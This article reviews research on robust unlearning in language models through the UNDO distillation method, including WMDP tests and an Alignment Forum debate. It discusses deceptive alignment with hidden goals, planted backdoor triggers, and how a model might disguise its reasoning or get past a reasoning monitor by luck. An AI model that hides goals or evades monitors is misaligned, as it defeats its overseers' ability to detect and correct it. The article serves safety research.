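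To find good settings for the other methods, the team tried eight configurations each of SAM and RepNoise and twelve learning rates for UNDIAL. The comparison is still uneven, because those methods use far less compute than UNDO. GradDiff and MaxEnt took at most 100 steps in the earlier experiments, whereas UNDO at this setting retrains on a fifth to a third of the original data. None of the other methods reached UNDO's robustness at any of the settings tried.

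### Weapons-related knowledge

Korean and multiplication are convenient test subjects because they are easy to separate from English and addition. Dangerous knowledge is more entangled with harmless knowledge, so Addie Foote tested UNDO on the biology and cybersecurity sections of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its multiple-choice questions stand in for knowledge useful in building weapons. She used Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights that Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens.

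The unlearning step was already difficult because the WMDP benchmark's texts to forget and texts to retain differ in many ways besides how dangerous they are. A model could learn to tell them apart by some irrelevant feature, do badly on the forget texts, and still answer the benchmark's questions. The team therefore had Google's Gemini Flash write questions and answers from both collections, so that the two sets would share a format and differ mainly in subject.

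Foote then unlearned the model with MaxEnt or RMU and applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. The attacks were more varied than before, using different mixtures of data, different formats and longer texts, and some shrank the weights by a further 5% before relearning. RepNoise resisted some of the attacks well but was much weaker against those that shrank the weights first, so a test with a single attack could have made it look either good or bad.

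UNDO slowed relearning in both subjects and with both unlearning methods, but it also made the model worse in general, lowering its MMLU score by about 5 percentage points on average. In balancing resistance to relearning against general performance, UNDO was among the best methods for biology and competitive for cybersecurity. Other methods offered a similar balance, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the language and arithmetic experiments.

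More damage would probably have made the model more robust, but the team couldn't repair that much damage. The table shows the MMLU score after distillation for different values of α, with β at 0.

| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would produce a score of 0.25. At the setting that had worked so well for language and arithmetic, the model had lost all the ability that MMLU measures.

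Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google used to train the model, and didn't have Google's original data. A run took about seven hours on a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. They expect a company with its own data and far more compute to avoid the problem.

The explanation fits the earlier experiments, in which larger values of α always required more data for the repair. If Gemma-2-2B needed the same share of its training data as the small models did at α = 0.6, the repair would take between 400 and 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. The experiment doesn't show whether large models need a smaller or larger share. The team also didn't try distilling Gemma-2-2B into a randomly initialised student, which would have been the most direct test of the paper's main claim on a realistic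 model.

Later work has made progress on WMDP without the same loss of general ability. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* adds MCU, a technique that concerns the minor components of a model's internal representations, to existing unlearning methods. After an attack, models unlearned with MCU recovered less knowledge in both biology and cybersecurity than models unlearned without it, and their MMLU scores were about the same or better.

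## What Lee concluded about unlearning, and the objections

Lee and colleagues posted a summary of their unlearning work on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 13 June 2025. The most detailed criticism in the comments came from Fabien Roger, co-author of the 2024 paper on whether unlearning removes information from a model's weights. Roger liked the idea and thought it less obvious than other readers did, because many people who work on unlearning never consider anything close to training from scratch. But he doubted that it differed much from data filtering, and he thought UNDO needed too much compute.

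### Is it data filtering by another route?

Roger understood RMU to make a model produce noise if a text looks harmful and otherwise predict as before. He argued that such a model contains an implicit classifier, and that distilling the model amounts to using that classifier as a filter. A developer could get much the same result by training an explicit classifier on a few labelled examples and running it over the training data. The student would then learn noise, or nothing, from text the classifier flags as harmful, and the original model's probabilities from the rest.

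(Roger also guessed at what happens inside an RMU model: it adds a large vector to the activations when the text is harmful and leaves them alone otherwise. If he is right, RMU trains something like Lee's own CAST rule into the weights.)

Lee replied that filtering requires a developer to predict which documents will produce a capability, while unlearning starts from harmful behaviour the developer has already seen. A dangerous capability may come from a combination of harmless-looking documents. The developer can also repeat the unlearning step, which takes little compute, until the model behaves as intended, and only then run the more compute-intensive distillation. Lee added that unlearning needs far fewer labels than filtering.

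The last point doesn't answer Roger's objection, because his classifier would need only the same small set of labels. He also questioned the benefit of repeated attempts. An unlearned model might fail to help anyone build a weapon but still predict the relevant training documents well, and the student would then learn from those predictions. The developer would therefore have to check the model on those documents too, and Roger thought checking a classifier on them would be about as informative.

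Addie Foote's better reply was that a teacher can leak knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities, and a developer wants the student to learn about only one of them. The developer deletes every sentence about the secret site but keeps "The company's data centre is in", followed by the name of the other city. A teacher trained on text about both sites will give both cities a high probability after "in". The student learns about the secret site by matching those probabilities, even though the sentence never mentions it.

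The team had seen something like this in a pilot experiment on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories used to train very small models. They removed the forget data from the distillation text, but the student still did well on that data. The same procedure worked in the language experiment, presumably because Korean and English text have little in common.

Leakage is a problem for Roger's scheme, in which the student copies the original model on the texts that pass the filter, but not for ordinary filtering, in which a new model trains on the text itself without a teacher. Roger saw the point but suspected that unlearned teachers leak as well. If RMU barely changes a model's predictions on harmless text, those predictions should leak whatever the original model's predictions did. He was about 60% sure of this. Foote expected the small differences on harmless text to matter,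 but the team hadn't tested this.

Another TinyStories pilot suggests that Roger was right to worry. The team unlearned a small model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the result into a student. The student relearned the ability quickly under attack, which the team says would not have happened with data filtering. This is a counterexample to the paper's title, and the team reported it only in a footnote to the forum post. Distillation probably failed here because trees are hard to separate from the rest of a children's story. A student can learn something about trees from the teacher's predictions after "The cat climbed up the", even if the next word is "stairs". Dangerous biology is probably more like trees than like Korean, since it shares most of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology.

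### The price of robustness

Roger's other complaint was that UNDO needs about 30% of the compute of training from scratch to get half the robustness of data filtering, which he called "brutally expensive". He had hoped for near-perfect robustness with 1% of the compute, and guessed that future methods would achieve this by damaging the weights more selectively.

Lee answered that the attack was extremely strong and that developers previously had no way to trade compute for robustness. Roger agreed with both points. He was willing to bet that UNDO would make a model harder to jailbreak even at 1% of training compute, although the team had run no such experiment. He still saw little reason to run UNDO with half the compute of retraining, because full distillation would not take much more compute and would work better. But he conceded that a run at about 10% could be a good rehearsal for a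 full distillation, and that this made UNDO "much more relevant" than he had thought.

These percentages may not carry over to large companies. One commenter had expected full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as the original training, but in Lee's experiments the two took about the same amount. A member of the team was also surprised and suggested two possible reasons. They had never adjusted the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities and can affect how fast a student learns. They had also trained the original models too briefly, which makes distillation's relative share of compute look larger. If either explanation is right, a company could need a smaller share than the paper reports. A company that already planned to distil its model would need little extra compute beyond the unlearning step.

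One suggestion was that damaging only some of the weights might further reduce the compute needed. The team replied that this depends on how broad the capability is and how widely it is spread through the weights. Interpretability research has found that models often store particular facts in particular places, so facts are good targets. Deception is a much worse target because it combines several abilities, such as working out what is true and what other people believe. The team had also tried adding the noise in several smaller rounds. Adding it all at once allowed faster repair for the same robustness, but they didn't study this thoroughly.

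### Lee's case against cheap unlearning

Lee's essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* goes further than the paper. He wrote the essay in late 2025, shortly before the team presented its work at NeurIPS, and says it relies heavily on intuition.

Lee first argues that robust unlearning would help developers make a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Most safety cases have to show that a model won't do something harmful, or that its developers would catch it if it did. If a model robustly lacks the knowledge it would need, developers can argue instead that it can't do the harm. Lee's example is a model with a secret goal of infiltrating safety research. It could do less damage without knowledge of where researchers hold their discussions or what their tests look like.

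Lee thinks this kind of ignorance is very hard to create after training. A network learns whatever weights help it predict text, and the same weights support many behaviours. He loosely compares them to sufficient statistics, which are summaries that keep all the information in a dataset that is relevant to some estimate. What people regard as a single capability isn't stored separately in such a summary. Removing it means reorganising the structure that supports it, and Lee expects this to be harder when more of the structure has to change.

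Lee concludes that researchers may be looking for an impossible method, one that achieves robust unlearning with little compute. Existing methods don't do this, he writes, and "I suspect that no method will." He also suggests that the goal may be incoherent. In his view, a model that has learned a capability can lose it only through heavy damage to its weights, and even that doesn't guarantee the loss. The amount of damage needed will depend on the model's size, the length of its training and the capability itself.

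The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. Oracle matching showed that training on outputs alone can't guarantee robustness, but methods that change the weights or activations more directly might still be robust. The compute UNDO needs also doesn't establish how much robust unlearning needs in general. UNDO is a fairly crude method that damages every weight, including those unrelated to the forbidden subject, and then repairs them all. A more selective method might need much less compute.

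As further evidence, Lee says that a small change to an unlearned model's weights can usually restore the capability. But this describes the models that existing methods produce, and Lee has no formal argument that all unlearned models must be like this. He makes an exception for sparse, fully interpretable models, if they can be built at the scale of leading systems. His team's remarks about facts suggest another exception, since a fact stored in one place might be easy to remove even from an ordinary model.

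So "no method will" is a reasonable bet about broad capabilities and a weaker one about narrow facts. "Incoherent" is too strong in either case, because a goal can be very hard to achieve and still make sense. Some experienced researchers share Lee's pessimism. Maini (2026), who had worked on unlearning for several years, called fixes after training a dead end because what models learn is too entangled. Maini was announcing an alternative at the time, a model architecture called NULLs that makes knowledge removable by design.

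Lee does accept that cheap suppression may be enough for developers who don't face a determined attacker.

### Could distillation leave hidden misalignment behind?

The more hopeful half of the essay is about distillation. Companies already distil large models, and Lee sees this as a rare case in which a safety measure fits what they want to do anyway. He also speculates that distillation could help with deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when its developers are watching but keeps some other goal. A fresh student is trained only on the good behaviour, so it might become what the teacher pretends to be. Lee reasons that networks mostly interpolate between their training examples, so if every example is safe, unsafe behaviour may lie outside the region the student has learned to cover.

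Lee cites 2025 research on subliminal learning by Alex Cloud and others as support. In one experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another copy of the same underlying model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too. In Lee's summary, traits pass from a teacher model to a student model through unrelated data only when the two share their initial weights.

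A simplified calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights equal the student's plus a small change δ. Their outputs on some text then differ by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step, with learning rate η, to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of this step with δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

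δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about. Training on number lists can therefore make the student more like the teacher in ways unrelated to numbers. If the two models start from unrelated weights, δ is large, the approximation fails, and the student can match the outputs in some other way.

This is good news for Unlearn-and-Distill, whose student starts from fresh random weights. It is less good for UNDO, whose student keeps a fraction 1 − α of each of the teacher's weights. From the formula for the damage, the gap between teacher and student is

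δ = θ − θ′ = α(θ − βN)

When α is small, the calculation roughly applies, and repair tends to move the student back towards the weights that still support the hidden capability. This fits the arithmetic experiment, in which UNDO made little difference until α reached about 0.55. It fits the language experiment less well, because UNDO already helped at α = 0.2. In the test on weapons-related knowledge, β was 0 and α was 0.25, so δ was a quarter of θ, and the student could in principle have repaired itself by scaling its weights back up. UNDO still slowed relearning, so the repair can't have been that simple. But a developer worried about hidden traits has good reason to prefer a fresh student.

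Even a fresh student may not be enough, because leakage of the kind Foote described works through the content of the predictions and doesn't depend on shared weights. A goal may also be harder to remove this way than a body of knowledge. An unlearned model's predictions on Korean contain almost no information about the language, but a deceptive model's good behaviour might come from reasoning about whether anyone is watching, and a student trained to reproduce that behaviour could learn the reasoning too. If it did, developers would struggle to find out, because they would have no oracle for comparison and might not know which hidden goal to test for.

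The team was more cautious than this in the forum discussion. One member thought that good outward behaviour, such as resistance to jailbreaks, would probably carry over to a student and might even become more robust, but was unsure about scheming and hidden goals. The member also warned that misalignment could emerge in any training after distillation. This matters in practice because, according to the forum post, companies typically distil before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

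Another commenter suggested testing whether UNDO would remove a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted in a language model before unlearning. The forbidden material comes back whenever the trigger appears. Researchers had already tried this attack on image generators. Lee's team questioned how realistic it was, but it would still be a useful test of Lee's speculation, because the researchers would know exactly what they had hidden.

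### Planning for removal before training

If removing a capability after training takes so many resources, developers could prepare for its removal from the start. Lee pointed to gradient routing, a method that Cloud, Turner and Goldman-Wetzler had helped develop in 2024. It sets aside a small part of the model's weights for the forbidden subject, and training examples from that subject update only those weights. After training, the developer deletes them, which ideally removes the capability. Lee was also excited about a newer, similar method, Selective GradienT Masking.

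Lee notes that a developer has to decide before training what might need removing. This gives up the main advantage he had claimed for unlearning in his reply to Roger, that developers can respond to behaviour they have already seen. Gradient routing therefore suits capabilities that developers can foresee wanting to remove, such as knowledge of biological weapons, while distillation suits dangerous capabilities that may surprise them.

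Plain data filtering has also turned out to be more practical for foreseeable dangers than Lee's team suggested. In 2025, researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of a language model's training data using less than 1% of the total training compute. A filter that needed little compute cleared most documents, and a more compute-intensive one checked only the rest. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, a far longer attack than the 500 steps in Lee's experiments.

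That strongly supports Roger's view that software can do most of the labelling. But a developer who finds a gap in the filter still has to retrain the model, so unlearning followed by distillation is most attractive when the model already exists and the company plans to distil it anyway.

### Can a capable model work it out again?

One objection to all these methods is that a capable model might recover what its developers removed, by reasoning from related knowledge or looking it up. The filtered models showed part of this problem, because they could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt.

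Lee's team replied that reasoning about a field is harder without experience of it, so unlearning should at least slow a model down. Some details, such as the security measures at a particular data centre, are hard to deduce from general knowledge. The team also expected a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but not yet able to rederive what they have lost. This last argument has weakened more than the others, because models have become much better at long chains of reasoning and tool use since June 2025.

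Finally, the team argued that monitors have more to notice when a model has to work out a dangerous procedure step by step, or search for it, than when it remembers the procedure. Lee also relies on this argument in the essay, on the condition that models continue to reason in natural language that people can read.

One commenter doubted that monitoring would be enough, because developers would stop only the chains of reasoning towards forbidden knowledge that the monitor caught. The rest would continue, perhaps through luck or because the model had disguised its reasoning. A member of Lee's team answered that stopping a chain of reasoning does not teach the model to disguise its reasoning unless developers also train on the result. That addresses disguise learned from being caught, but a model that makes thousands of attempts could still get past the monitor by luck, and would need to do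 so only once.
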